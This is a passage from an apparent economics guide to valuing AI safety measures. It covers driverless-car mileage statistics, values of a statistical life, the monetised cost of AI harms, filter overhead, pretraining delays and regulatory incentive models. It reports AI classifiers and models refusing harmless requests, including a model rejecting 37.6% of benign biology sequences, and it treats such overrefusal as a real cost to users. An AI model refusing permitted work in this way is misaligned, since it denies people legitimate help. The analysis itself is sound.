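Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. The US death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles, so showing that a fleet was no worse would take 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death. The same rule gives much smaller numbers for the more common harms:

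| Harm | Human rate per 100 million miles (2013) | Event-free miles needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |

These are minimum distances, since a real fleet will have some crashes. Measuring a death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the death rate of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the first distance and 400 years to cover 8.8 billion miles. At the time, Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles.

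Waymo's studies have since reached statistical significance in roughly the order the rule predicts. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (2024) covered 7.1 million miles and showed statistically significant reductions in police-reported crashes and in injuries of any kind. The 2025 study covered 56.7 million miles and was the first to show such reductions in airbag deployments and serious injuries. It also takes fewer miles to detect a large reduction, such as 90%, than a small one, such as 20%.

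Waymo has now driven almost exactly the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. At the pace of more than 4 million miles a week that it reported earlier in 2026, it would have passed that mark in July. But those miles include at least one death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, an article on tucson.com, an Arizona news site, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and was killed by another car, whose driver fled. The Waymo doesn't appear to have caused the crash, but the comparison includes crashes regardless of fault. With one death, the upper bound rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so Waymo would need about 435 million miles to bring it below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

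That national benchmark isn't ideal for Waymo, because it includes freeways and counts deaths rather than vehicles in fatal crashes. In the IIHS data, human drivers on city streets were in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been in about 6 over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo has confirmed three crashes involving serious injury or death, but it doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, saying it hasn't driven far enough for a significant result. If all three were fatal, that would be half the human number, but a fleet no safer than humans would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time. If only one was fatal, the chance of a result at least that low would be about 2%.

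The rule also assumes the rate stays constant, but Waymo's miles come from many versions of its software. A new version could be safer or more dangerous than the record suggests. On the other hand, the rule ignores all evidence except mileage. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system safety mailing list, argues that it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to what engineers already knew from design and testing. That approach can justify confidence with fewer miles, but only if the earlier evidence is good.

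### From crashes averted to deaths averted

If Waymo's benchmark is right, its cars averted an estimated 841 injury crashes, with a range of about 810 to 870 after allowing for chance. The number of fatal crashes averted is much less certain. If three of Waymo's crashes were fatal and human drivers would have had six, the same method gives a range from five averted to three added.

If fatal crashes fell by the same 82% as injury crashes, about five were averted, but the true reduction could be larger or smaller. The 82% is an average over very different kinds of crash. Waymo's injury crashes fell by 96% for collisions between vehicles at intersections and by only 48% for rear-end collisions. Fatal crashes have their own mix of causes. Many involve speeding, drunk driving or unbelted passengers, and a car that obeys the speed limit and has no human driver could avert more than 82% of them.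 A rare software fault could make the reduction smaller by causing deaths in situations that produce few minor crashes.

Deaths therefore need a separate severity band in the valuation, with its own range, so the analyst can see whether the net value changes sign within that range.

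## Putting a money value on a minor harm

To compare 841 averted injury crashes with the cost of averting them, an analyst needs a money value for an injury. Transport regulators have published such values for years, deriving them from the value of preventing a death.

### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the amount people would pay in total for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) gives the example of a woman who would pay $1,000 to cut her annual risk of death by 1 in 10,000. If 10,000 people would each pay that much for the same reduction, they would prevent one death on average for a total of $10 million, which is their VSL.

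The value of a statistical life (VSL) applies to small changes in risk and does not measure what anyone would pay to avoid certain death. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying might pay $5,000 to avoid a risk five times as large, but few people could pay $5 million to avoid a 50% risk. The same problem makes the VSL a poor way to value the risk of human extinction.

Economists mostly infer the value of a statistical life (VSL) from wages. Dangerous jobs pay more than similar safe ones, and the difference shows how much money workers accept for the extra risk. The US Department of Transportation found 15 suitable wage studies and discarded six, including two with estimates of $22 million and $36 million that it considered implausibly high. The other nine averaged $9.1 million in 2012 dollars. The department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical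 Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which it updates as prices and incomes rise, now gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $13.7 million for 2024.

Under the 2016 guidance, analysts should also repeat their calculations with a low and a high VSL. Scaled to today's figure, those would be about $8 million and $20 million.

### The injury scale

The department values an injury as a fraction of the VSL:

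| Injury | Fraction of VSL | Value at $14.2 million | Number equal to one death |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | 0.003 | $42,600 | 333 |
| Moderate | 0.047 | $667,400 | 21 |
| Serious | 0.105 | $1.49 million | 9.5 |
| Severe | 0.266 | $3.78 million | 3.8 |
| Critical | 0.593 | $8.42 million | 1.7 |

At the 2024 value of a statistical life (VSL), preventing a minor injury was worth $41,100. Whatever the VSL, this method counts 333 minor injuries as equal to one death, though some philosophers deny that any number of minor injuries can equal a death.

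The fractions come from quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which weight each year of life by the person's health, so a year at 80% of full health counts as 0.8. Researchers estimated the share of remaining QALYs that a victim loses to each kind of injury. A victim with several injuries gets only the fraction for the worst one.

Waymo's figures allow a rough application. They imply that about 54 of the 841 averted crashes would have caused a serious injury or a death. Suppose that five of those would have killed one person each, that the other 49 would have seriously injured one person each, and that the remaining 787 would have caused one minor injury each:

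787 minor injuries × $42,600 = $34 million

49 serious injuries × $1.49 million = $73 million

5 deaths × $14.2 million = $71 million

Minor injuries make up 94% of the count and 19% of the value. The total value depends heavily on how the analyst classifies injuries by severity. If a tenth of the 787 injuries were reclassified as moderate, it would rise by $49 million.

These values cover lost quality of life, but crashes have other costs too. The US regulator of trucks and buses values its own rules using the *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025), which adds medical bills, lost work, legal costs, traffic delays and property damage. It puts the average cost of a truck or bus crash in its "non-injury" category at about $49,000.

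An analyst should not apply the 0.003 factor to an AI incident just because a database rates it "minor". On this scale, a minor injury is valued at $42,600, which is 213 times the $200 assumed earlier for each incident that the misuse filter prevents. A wasted hour, which a database might also rate "minor", is worth far less than that injury.

US regulators generally use the same value of a statistical life (VSL) for victims of all ages, which matters for measures that protect teenagers from chatbots. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission set the VSL for under-18s at twice the adult figure, but it withdrew that guidance in February 2026. The commission objected that the evidence came from four small groups of hypothetical survey questions, none about product injuries, and that the value of a person's safety would halve on their 18th birthday (Federal Register, 2026). The Department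 of Transportation recommends using the same VSL for children and telling decision-makers separately that the people at risk are children.

### Harms that are not injuries

No regulator publishes a comparable scale for AI incidents. Oxford Economics, an economic consultancy, and HCLTech, an IT company, have started on one for US financial firms. Alfi and Cone (2026), in *Mapping the unknown*, say nobody knows the total cost of AI incidents because nobody tracks them consistently. Under their framework, firms would record each incident's type, cause and impact, and details such as the kind of AI involved. HCLTech's *Measuring AI Incidents and Impacts in the US Financial Sector* lists five types of incident, including trading anomalies and compliance failures, and reports that no company filings with the US financial regulator explicitly mentioned AI incidents. The framework could eventually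 produce good cost data, but Oxford Economics has not yet tested it with people in the industry, and it doesn't supply unit values.

For now, analysts have to borrow values from other fields. The simplest method is to add up the direct loss, meaning the money or property the victim lost and the cost of putting things right. This is easy to check but leaves out a lot. *Economic and social cost of crime* (2026), from the UK's interior ministry, the Home Office, estimates that the average fraud against an individual in England and Wales costs £2,880. Only £1,010 of that is money lost to the fraudster. Emotional harm accounts for £610, lost work for £360 and health care for £280, and the rest covers prevention, banks' responses, police and courts.

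Time lost is the next easiest harm to value. Cornwell and Watkins (2026), in *Economic and social cost of fraud 2023 to 2024*, set out the Home Office's formula:

lost output = chance of the effect × working hours lost × hourly wage × employment rate

The hours lost include time off and slower work afterwards. The formula measures output, so it assigns no value to a retired person's wasted afternoon. An AI valuation should also put a value on free time, since many chatbot users aren't at work.

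For emotional harm, Cornwell and Watkins use QALYs:

emotional harm = chance of the effect × fall in quality of life × duration in years × value of a healthy year

The Home Office values a healthy year at £70,000, or about $91,000 at $1.30 to the pound. American estimates are far higher. W. Kip Viscusi estimates from US wages and job risks that a year of life is worth $600,000 to $800,000, according to the study abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (2026). An analyst who uses the British value for anxiety and the American value of a statistical life (VSL) for injuries will therefore undervalue anxiety several times over relative to injuries.

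Willingness-to-pay surveys ask people how much they would pay to avoid a harm. They can value things that have no market price, such as lost family photos, but the amounts people state often don't rise in proportion to the risk. Suppose people would pay $20 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing their photos and $25 to avoid a 2-in-1,000 chance. The first answer implies that the photos are worth $20,000, and the second implies $12,500.

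Wellbeing valuation uses a harm's effect on life satisfaction to estimate its money value, without asking people for a price. Researchers compare the life satisfaction of victims with that of similar people who were not harmed, then work out what change in income would have the same effect. If harassment lowers life satisfaction as much as losing £5,000 of income does, they value the harassment at £5,000. The effect of income is difficult to isolate, and if researchers underestimate it by half, every value they calculate will be twice as high as it should be.

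### Values for five typical AI harms

The table applies these methods to harms that an AI system might cause. The first three rows use invented inputs, and the last two use Home Office averages.

| Harm | Calculation | Value per incident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad advice | Half an hour wasted at $40 an hour, plus a 1-in-20 chance of losing $500 | $45 |
| Wrongly deleted file | Three hours to redo the work at $40 an hour | $120 |
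| Harassment | A 50% chance of anxiety that lowers quality of life by 10% for a month | £290 |
| Privacy breach | Average cybercrime, without prevention costs | £600 |
| Small fraud | Average fraud, without prevention costs | £2,610 |

The last two values leave out prevention costs. *Economic and social costs of crime 2019 to 2020* (Haslam, Acres and colleagues, 2026) notes that people are unlikely to spend less on burglar alarms when crime falls slightly, so a measure with a small effect doesn't save that money. A measure that greatly reduced fraud might reduce spending on prevention.

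Bad advice is the hardest of the five to value because its consequences vary so much. If the advice were medical and had a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing the user, that risk would add $142, more than three times the value of everything else in that row, so those rare deaths belong in their own severity band.

The harassment figure depends mostly on the value of a healthy year. If that value is $700,000, the middle of Viscusi's range, the harassment figure would be about $2,900. The Home Office values the physical and emotional harm of violence without injury at £3,850. This may be a useful comparison for threatening messages, but it's probably too high for a rude chatbot.

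The privacy figure is also rough, because the Home Office's cybercrime category combines computer viruses with unauthorised access to personal information and uses 2019–20 prices. Leaking an email address probably does less than £600 of harm, while leaking someone's therapy conversations could do much more.

These values raise the misuse filter's estimated benefit, but not enough to justify its cost. If all 125 incidents it averted in the earlier calculation were average frauds, the benefit would be about $425,000 instead of $25,000, still only a seventh of the filter's $3 million cost.

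The Home Office averages cover all crimes, reported or not. Victims report about 14% of frauds in England and Wales, so a measure that cuts reported frauds by 100 probably prevents about 700 in total, provided the reporting rate hasn't changed.

### Working down from a total

The calculations in the table are bottom-up, meaning the analyst values one incident and then multiplies by the number averted. Top-down valuation starts with the total cost of a category of harm. The analyst can divide that total by the number of incidents to get a unit value, as the Home Office does for costs that can't be traced to a particular victim. For example, UK banks spend about £871 million a year on preventing fraud against individuals, or £274 per fraud. The analyst can also multiply the total by the percentage of it that a measure removes.

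The most careful total relevant to AI misuse is for cybercrime. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, a report for the AI policy institute GovAI, estimate that it costs the world about $500 billion a year. They add three components:

- **Businesses, $200 billion.** In a UK government survey, 43% of businesses had suffered a breach or attack in the past year. Of those, 16% had a bad outcome, and their worst incident cost £8,260 on average. That comes to about $726 per business surveyed. Lukosiute and colleagues triple it to allow for other incidents, multiply by 1.4 million UK businesses, and use GDP to scale up to the public sector and the rest of the world.
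- **Individuals, $200 billion.** A survey of about 10,000 US adults implies an average yearly loss of $49 per adult from six kinds of cybercrime. Lukosiute and colleagues adjust for inflation and for the crimes that the survey missed, then scale up by population and GDP.
- **Defence, $100 billion.** Organisations spend about $200 billion a year on cybersecurity. Lukosiute and colleagues assume that half of it pays for responding to attacks, which the business figure already includes, and count only the other half.

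The 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion needs to be that wide, partly because the tripling is a guess. The report also gives two figures, 30% and 14%, for the six surveyed crimes' share of cybercrime against individuals. The calculation uses 30%. With 14%, losses to individuals would be about $440 billion and the total about $740 billion.

Lukosiute and colleagues stress that most of the harm from cybercrime comes from many small incidents, while AI companies' safety policies tend to focus on single disasters. WannaCry, a 2017 ransomware attack and one of the most expensive ever, cost at most about $10 billion, or 2% of their yearly total for cybercrime. If AI increased ordinary cybercrime by 20%, it would add $100 billion a year, an amount that some companies' policies have treated as catastrophic. An increase of 0.2% would add $1 billion, the damage threshold in California's AI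 safety law, SB 53. Cheaper versions of existing scams would be enough to cause either increase, without any new kind of attack.

By the same arithmetic, a safety measure that cut global cybercrime by 0.01% would be worth $50 million a year. But the total is too uncertain to reveal even a 20% change, so the analyst has to estimate the measure's effect separately.

### Common errors

A common error is to count a transfer of money as a loss to society. When a bank refunds a fraud victim £1,000, the bank bears the loss instead of the victim, so adding the victim's loss to the bank's would count the same £1,000 twice. The Home Office therefore leaves out refunds and insurance payouts, but it includes the cost of administering insurance claims.

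Theft is also a transfer, because the thief has the money. Both the Home Office and Lukosiute et al. still count all of it as a loss, giving the thief's gain no weight. That seems reasonable for crime but not for honest mistakes. If a shop's chatbot wrongly gives 1,000 customers a $50 discount, the shop loses $50,000 and the customers gain $50,000, so the loss to society is only the time people spend sorting it out. A valuation of the shop's own losses would include the full $50,000, which is fine as long as it is labelled that way.

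An analyst who combines methods can also count the same harm twice. Someone who says they would pay £3,000 to avoid a fraud has presumably already allowed for the money they would lose, so the analyst shouldn't add the £1,010 of direct loss. Privacy breaches raise a similar problem, because criminals often steal personal data to commit fraud. If the analyst includes those later frauds in the cost of the breach, they shouldn't count them again under fraud.

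Publicised cases are a poor source of averages. The average loss per complaint to the FBI's internet crime centre is about $19,000, compared with about $1,300 (£1,010) in the British survey. The FBI's figure is higher partly because it includes businesses and different crimes, and partly because victims with large losses are more likely to complain. News reports are even more selective. Using the £140,000 deepfake scam from the AI Incident Database as a typical fraud would overstate the average loss about 140 times.

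This error can produce absurd totals. Lukosiute and colleagues describe a 2018 RAND model that took the share of revenue companies had lost in about 900 recorded cyber incidents and applied it to whole industries. The result was $22.5 trillion, about 22% of world GDP. Security companies and their publicists also have an incentive to favour large numbers. *Cybercrime To Cost The World $12.2 Trillion Annually By 2031* (Braue, 2025) cites a prediction of $10.5 trillion for 2025 by the research firm Cybersecurity Ventures, which is 21 times the GovAI estimate.

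Surveys of ordinary victims can miss the largest losses, which therefore need separate evidence. The UK business survey got its cost data from fewer than 80 large businesses, so including or missing one giant employer could change the average considerably.

Rounding tiny harms down to zero, as analysts sometimes do, is a mistake because frequent small harms can add up to a large cost. Haslam and colleagues estimate that the average theft from a business costs £570, the least of the six business crimes they value. But the 9.6 million thefts a year cost £5.5 billion in total, more than any of the others except robbery. Similarly, a wrong chatbot answer that wastes one minute costs 67 cents if time is worth $40 an hour, so 100 million such answers a year would cost $67 million.

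In a net value calculation, leaving a harm's value blank has the same effect as setting it to zero. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting money values on the health benefits of its air pollution rules, saying the figures suggested too much certainty. Critics accused it of valuing human life at zero dollars. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* replies that the Clean Air Act never required the agency to weigh costs against monetised benefits, so it can still justify limits on pollution. That defence doesn't help an analyst who has to calculate net value. A wide range, such as $5 to $50 per incident, is better than a blank. If there is no basis even for a range, the analyst should list the harm as unpriced beside the total.

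## Counting the costs, including false refusals and delay

The $3 million a year for the misuse filter in the running example covers only the team that runs it. A full count also includes the computing power the filter uses, the harmless requests it blocks, any products it delays and any drop in other people's caution. Users and other companies bear many of these, so they don't appear in the company's accounts.

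### Staff and compliance

Staff costs are the easiest to find, but salaries can understate them because the real cost is the value of what the staff would have produced instead. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from expanding its models' capabilities to compliance, safety and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 other employees. If an engineer earning $500,000 a year would have added $2 million to the value of the company's products, the move costs $2 million. The salary isn't an additional cost, since the company would have paid it anyway.

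Estimates of what the EU's AI Act costs firms vary widely. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment considered a high-risk AI system worth about €170,000. It estimated that the supplier would spend €6,000–7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000–7,500 on verification, or 5–9% of the system's value. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, said in the same year that a small or medium-sized firm could pay up to €400,000. The higher figure includes setting up a quality management system from scratch, but a firm that already has one should count only the cost of the changes the Act requires. Both estimates predate the Act's rules for general-purpose models, so they are of little use for estimating what companies like Anthropic pay.

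### Computing and response time

Many safeguards are themselves AI models that read requests and responses. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives costs for two versions of a system that screens conversations for help with weapons of mass destruction:

| | First version | Second version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.38 percentage points more than without it | 0.05% of requests |

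A company that spends $100 million a year running its models would pay $23.7 million for the first version and about $1 million for the second. Most of the saving comes from running a check that uses little compute on every exchange and sending only the suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on the second version, reports a 40-fold saving over using the larger classifier alone. An analyst who used the first version's overhead to estimate the cost of the second would overstate it more than twentyfold.

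The newer figures may not apply to other products. The 1% is for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, a large model, and the same classifier could add a much bigger percentage to the cost of a small, cheap one. The 0.05% comes from one month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic.

Safeguards can also slow responses down. If a filter adds a fifth of a second to each of 1 billion responses a year, users wait about 56,000 extra hours, which is $2.2 million at $40 an hour. It's debatable whether anyone loses $40 an hour in delays that short. But an analyst who counts the minute a user loses to a wrong answer should count filter delays the same way.

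### False refusals

A false refusal is a harmless request that a safety measure blocks. Harmless requests usually far outnumber harmful ones, so even a fairly accurate filter can block more of the former than the latter. Suppose a chatbot receives 1 million requests, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest:

1,000 harmful requests × 95% = 950 stopped

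999,000 harmless requests × 1% = 9,990 false refusals

About 91% of the blocked requests are harmless. If each false refusal costs the user $0.50, or 45 seconds at $40 an hour, the total is $4,995. Dividing by 950 shows that each harmful request stopped must be worth at least $5.26 to make up for the false refusals alone. In general:

break-even value = cost per false refusal × number of false refusals ÷ number of harmful requests stopped

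The result depends heavily on how common harmful requests are and how often the filter makes mistakes. The table uses the same 95% catch rate and $0.50 cost.

| Harmful requests | Harmless requests blocked | Break-even value per harmful request stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | $0.52 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | $5.26 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | $52.63 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.38% | $2.00 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05% | $0.26 |

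Most stopped requests would not have led to an incident, so the cost of false refusals per averted incident is much higher than the $5.26 per stopped harmful request. In the earlier calculation for the misuse filter, 10,000 blocked requests averted 125 incidents, or one for every 80. If it also takes 80 stopped harmful requests to avert an incident here, each averted incident costs $421 in false refusals. Preventing an average fraud, worth about $3,400, would easily justify that cost. Preventing a minor harm such as bad advice ($45), a wrongly deleted file ($120) or harassment (about $380) would not, even if the filter cost nothing to run.

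Severe harms can justify far more false refusals. Suppose only 1 in 100 million requests seeks help with an attack that would cost $10 billion. To break even, the same filter would have to prevent an average of about $526,000 in damage for each harmful request it stops. It would do so if at least 1 in 19,000 of those requests would otherwise have led to the attack.

False refusals also matter more as traffic grows. At 1 million requests a year, they cost $4,995, which is trivial compared with a $3 million staff budget. At 1 billion requests, they cost about $5 million, while the staff budget may have barely changed.

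The $0.50 is a guess, and the true cost depends on what happens after a block. When a filter stops a request to Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026, Anthropic's own apps send the request to a less capable model, so the user loses only the difference in quality between the two answers. Developers who use the model through its API get no answer unless they turn on a similar fallback, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A block that halts an automated job overnight could cost far more than $0.50.

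### How much deployed filters block

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reports that the new model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The company had made them strict so that it could release the model sooner. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, recorded a fallback on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main set of tests. Neither figure is a false refusal rate, because a session can contain many requests, test tasks differ from everyday use, and some of the blocks were presumably correct.

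Anthropic has since adjusted the filters several times. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that a new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. An update in August cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in November, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those were the only two categories, cybersecurity accounted for about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks.

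These percentages show improvement, but an analyst can't convert them into money without knowing how many blocks there were and what share were mistakes. An 85% reduction could mean a thousand fewer false refusals or ten million fewer.

An average can also hide a high refusal rate for a small group of users. *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of screening in biological design, asked three Claude models to assess genetic or protein sequences. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of the harmless sequences, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6%, and Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37.6%. If biologists send 1 in 1,000 of a chatbot's requests and it refuses 37.6% of theirs, those refusals add less than 0.04 percentage points to the overall refusal rate. The average would look excellent while many biologists stopped using the product.

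An analyst should therefore estimate false refusals separately for the groups most affected and assign each group its own cost. In August, Anthropic said Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Losing a good research assistant for months sets a biologist back by much more than 45 seconds. Companies can reduce this loss by giving vetted professionals lighter safeguards, as Anthropic does, though the vetting takes time and money.

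### Delayed and abandoned products

An estimate should use the same counterfactual baseline for costs as for benefits. A company with an imprecise filter can release its product and accept the false refusals, or hold the product back until the filter improves. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, and says that waiting would have delayed general access by weeks or months. If it would otherwise have waited, users lost nothing from the blocked biology requests, because they would have had no access to Fable 5 at all.

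A more recent case shows why a delay's costs and benefits need separate estimates. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* reports that no safety incident prompted the delay, and that it helped the company move staff to security and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

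The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model to estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the delay, and Amodei says this research will make up some of the lost time, but by no means all of it.

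Suppose the new model would be worth $50 million a week more to users than the old one, its release slips by the full six weeks, and later models arrive on schedule. Suppose also that each extra week of preparation before dangerous capabilities arrive lowers the chance of a $10 billion catastrophe by 1 in 1,000, making it worth $10 million:

Cost of the later release: 6 weeks × $50 million = $300 million

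Benefit of the extra preparation: 2.5 days × $10 million a week ≈ $3.6 million

Using six weeks in the second line would give a benefit of $60 million, about 17 times too high. The security work needs a third estimate, because fixing a weakness can prevent harm whether or not dangerous capabilities arrive later. This work may well be the main benefit of the delay. But like blocked requests, the 18,000 fixes can't be counted as averted incidents, because attackers might never have found most of the weaknesses.

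A shorter delay can have a larger effect if it applies repeatedly. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates how far each waiting period would postpone two milestones if companies kept to it throughout the period of rapid AI progress:

| Waiting period | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
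| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5–5 months later |

These are medians from wide ranges. The comparison is also rough because they concern specific milestones, while the estimate for the training delay concerns dangerous capabilities in general. Still, Lifland considers the 14-day wait the bigger step if Anthropic keeps it up.

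Postponing powerful AI also postpones its benefits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues for slower progress but mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medical research, a delay could mean that more people die before a cure arrives. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, agree that slowing AI could mean giving up very large benefits. They recommend that the US now develop the ability to slow AI research, in case it later needs to. An analyst should value that preparation separately from an actual slowdown, since a government could pay for the preparation and never order a slowdown.

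The company's loss from a delay differs from society's. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. If customers switch to a rival's equally good model, Anthropic loses revenue, but most of that is a transfer to the rival. Society's loss is closer to the cost of switching, plus any difference in quality for customers who stay.

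Outsiders also can't check the length of the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. It accepts that the company probably moved something, because Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The share price doesn't show what the delay cost, because Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

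Abandoned products are even harder to value because they may have no launch date or customers to study. The analyst can start from the closest substitute people use and count only how much worse or more expensive it is.

### When other people take less care

Some people respond to a safety measure by taking fewer precautions themselves. Users may check a chatbot's answers less carefully if they know it has a filter, and companies may leave safety work to whichever firm the law regulates. This can cancel out part of the measure's benefit, as can users moving to other systems.

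*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show that a weak rule can lower total safety. In the simplest version of the game, a developer builds a general-purpose AI model with some level of safety. A second firm, the specialist, then adapts it for a particular use and can make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two firms share the revenue. Each unit of safety a firm adds costs it more than the last.

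Suppose both firms have the same costs, revenue equals the final level of safety, and they split it equally. A firm that adds *x* units of safety pays *x*². With no regulation, each firm adds 0.25, for a total of 0.5. Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.49. The rule looks harmless, since the product is already safer than that, but the developer can now add nothing and leave the specialist to do all the work:

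| | No rule | Specialist must reach 0.49 | Developer must reach 0.5, specialist 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer adds | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Specialist adds | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| Final safety | 0.5 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Developer's profit | 0.1875 | 0.245 | 0.25 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.1875 | 0.005 | 0.25 |

The developer gives up a little revenue but saves its entire safety budget. The specialist accepts this because it still makes a tiny profit. Without the rule, the developer couldn't do this, because the specialist would add only 0.25 and the product would earn much less.

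A fall from 0.5 to 0.49 is small, but a weaker rule can do more damage. With the same equal split, a required level of 0.38 lowers final safety by almost a quarter, from 0.5 to 0.38. If the required level is below 0.375, the developer earns more by contributing as before, so the rule has no effect. If it is above 0.5, the rule raises safety as long as the firms still find the product worth making.

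Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both firms get a share of the revenue, some weak rule on the specialist backfires. Regulating both firms can solve the problem, as the last column shows. Both would like to commit to more safety, but neither can trust the other to keep its promise. A rule that binds both firms makes their promises credible, so safety and profits both rise.

The model doesn't show how often this happens in practice. It treats safety as a single number that everyone can observe, and it leaves out lawsuits, reputational damage and developers' own concern for safety, any of which could keep a developer from cutting back. An analyst valuing a rule on downstream firms should check whether their suppliers reduce their own testing or safeguards after it takes effect. The analyst should subtract any resulting increase in incidents from the estimate of averted harm and not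 count it again as a cost.

### Do regulatory costs cause deaths?

Some critics of regulation argue that its costs kill people by lowering incomes, which leaves people with less to spend on things that keep them safe, such as home security and healthier living. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), an American free-market think tank, applies this argument to AI in *Important question* and suggests that roughly every $75 million in costs causes one death. At that rate, the $3 million misuse filter would cause one death every 25 years.

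If a statistical life is valued at $14.2 million, a rule whose only benefit is saving lives fails ordinary cost-benefit analysis once it costs more than that per life saved. This limit is much stricter than the $75 million per life above which, according to CEI, a regulation will kill more people than it saves.

CEI's argument could matter more for AI rules that aren't meant to save lives because, if the argument is right, the costs of those rules still cause deaths. The main reply is that the analyst has already counted this harm. If a rule costs someone $100, that $100 includes the value of whatever they would have bought with it, such as a smoke alarm or a gym membership. Adding the deaths that result from not buying those things counts part of the loss twice. Even if the analyst added them, one death per $75 million of costs, at a VSL of $14.2 million, would raise the costs by only 19%.

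The argument also applies to the harms that safety measures prevent, since fraud makes people poorer too. If every $75 million in lost income causes a death, the estimated $500 billion that cybercrime costs the world each year would cause about 6,700 deaths. An analyst who counts deaths as a cost of a fraud filter must also count the deaths the filter prevents by reducing fraud.

CEI is on firmer ground when it says that analysts should count the returns that compliance money would have earned elsewhere. But its own example exaggerates how quickly they add up. A $1 billion regulation saves 50 lives after five years, and $750 million of the cost would otherwise have gone into investments growing at 7% a year. The cost of causing one death starts at $75 million and rises by 2% a year. CEI says the growing losses cancel out the 50 lives after about 10 years, but on those assumptions it takes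 more than 30:

$750 million × 1.07³⁰ ÷ ($75 million × 1.02³⁰) ≈ 42 deaths

The remaining $250 million, which people would have spent instead of investing, adds only about three more.

The $75 million figure is also uncertain. Richer people tend to be healthier partly because illness reduces income, so an estimate that ignores this will attribute too many deaths to lost income. The figure also depends on who pays, because a loss that might force poor households to cut back on smoke alarms or medicine is unlikely to have that effect on wealthy shareholders.

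## Whether preventing minor incidents also prevents severe ones

If minor and severe incidents have the same causes, a measure that stops the minor ones is worth more than preventing the minor ones alone. Suppose a workplace programme prevents 29 minor injuries a year, which is worth about $1.24 million on the US Department of Transportation's scale. If preventing those also prevents one serious injury, worth $1.49 million, the programme's value more than doubles. If the serious injury has a different cause, the programme doesn't prevent it, and its value stays at about $1.24 million.

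Workplace safety specialists have argued about this for almost a century, and they have much better data than anyone has for AI.

### The accident triangle

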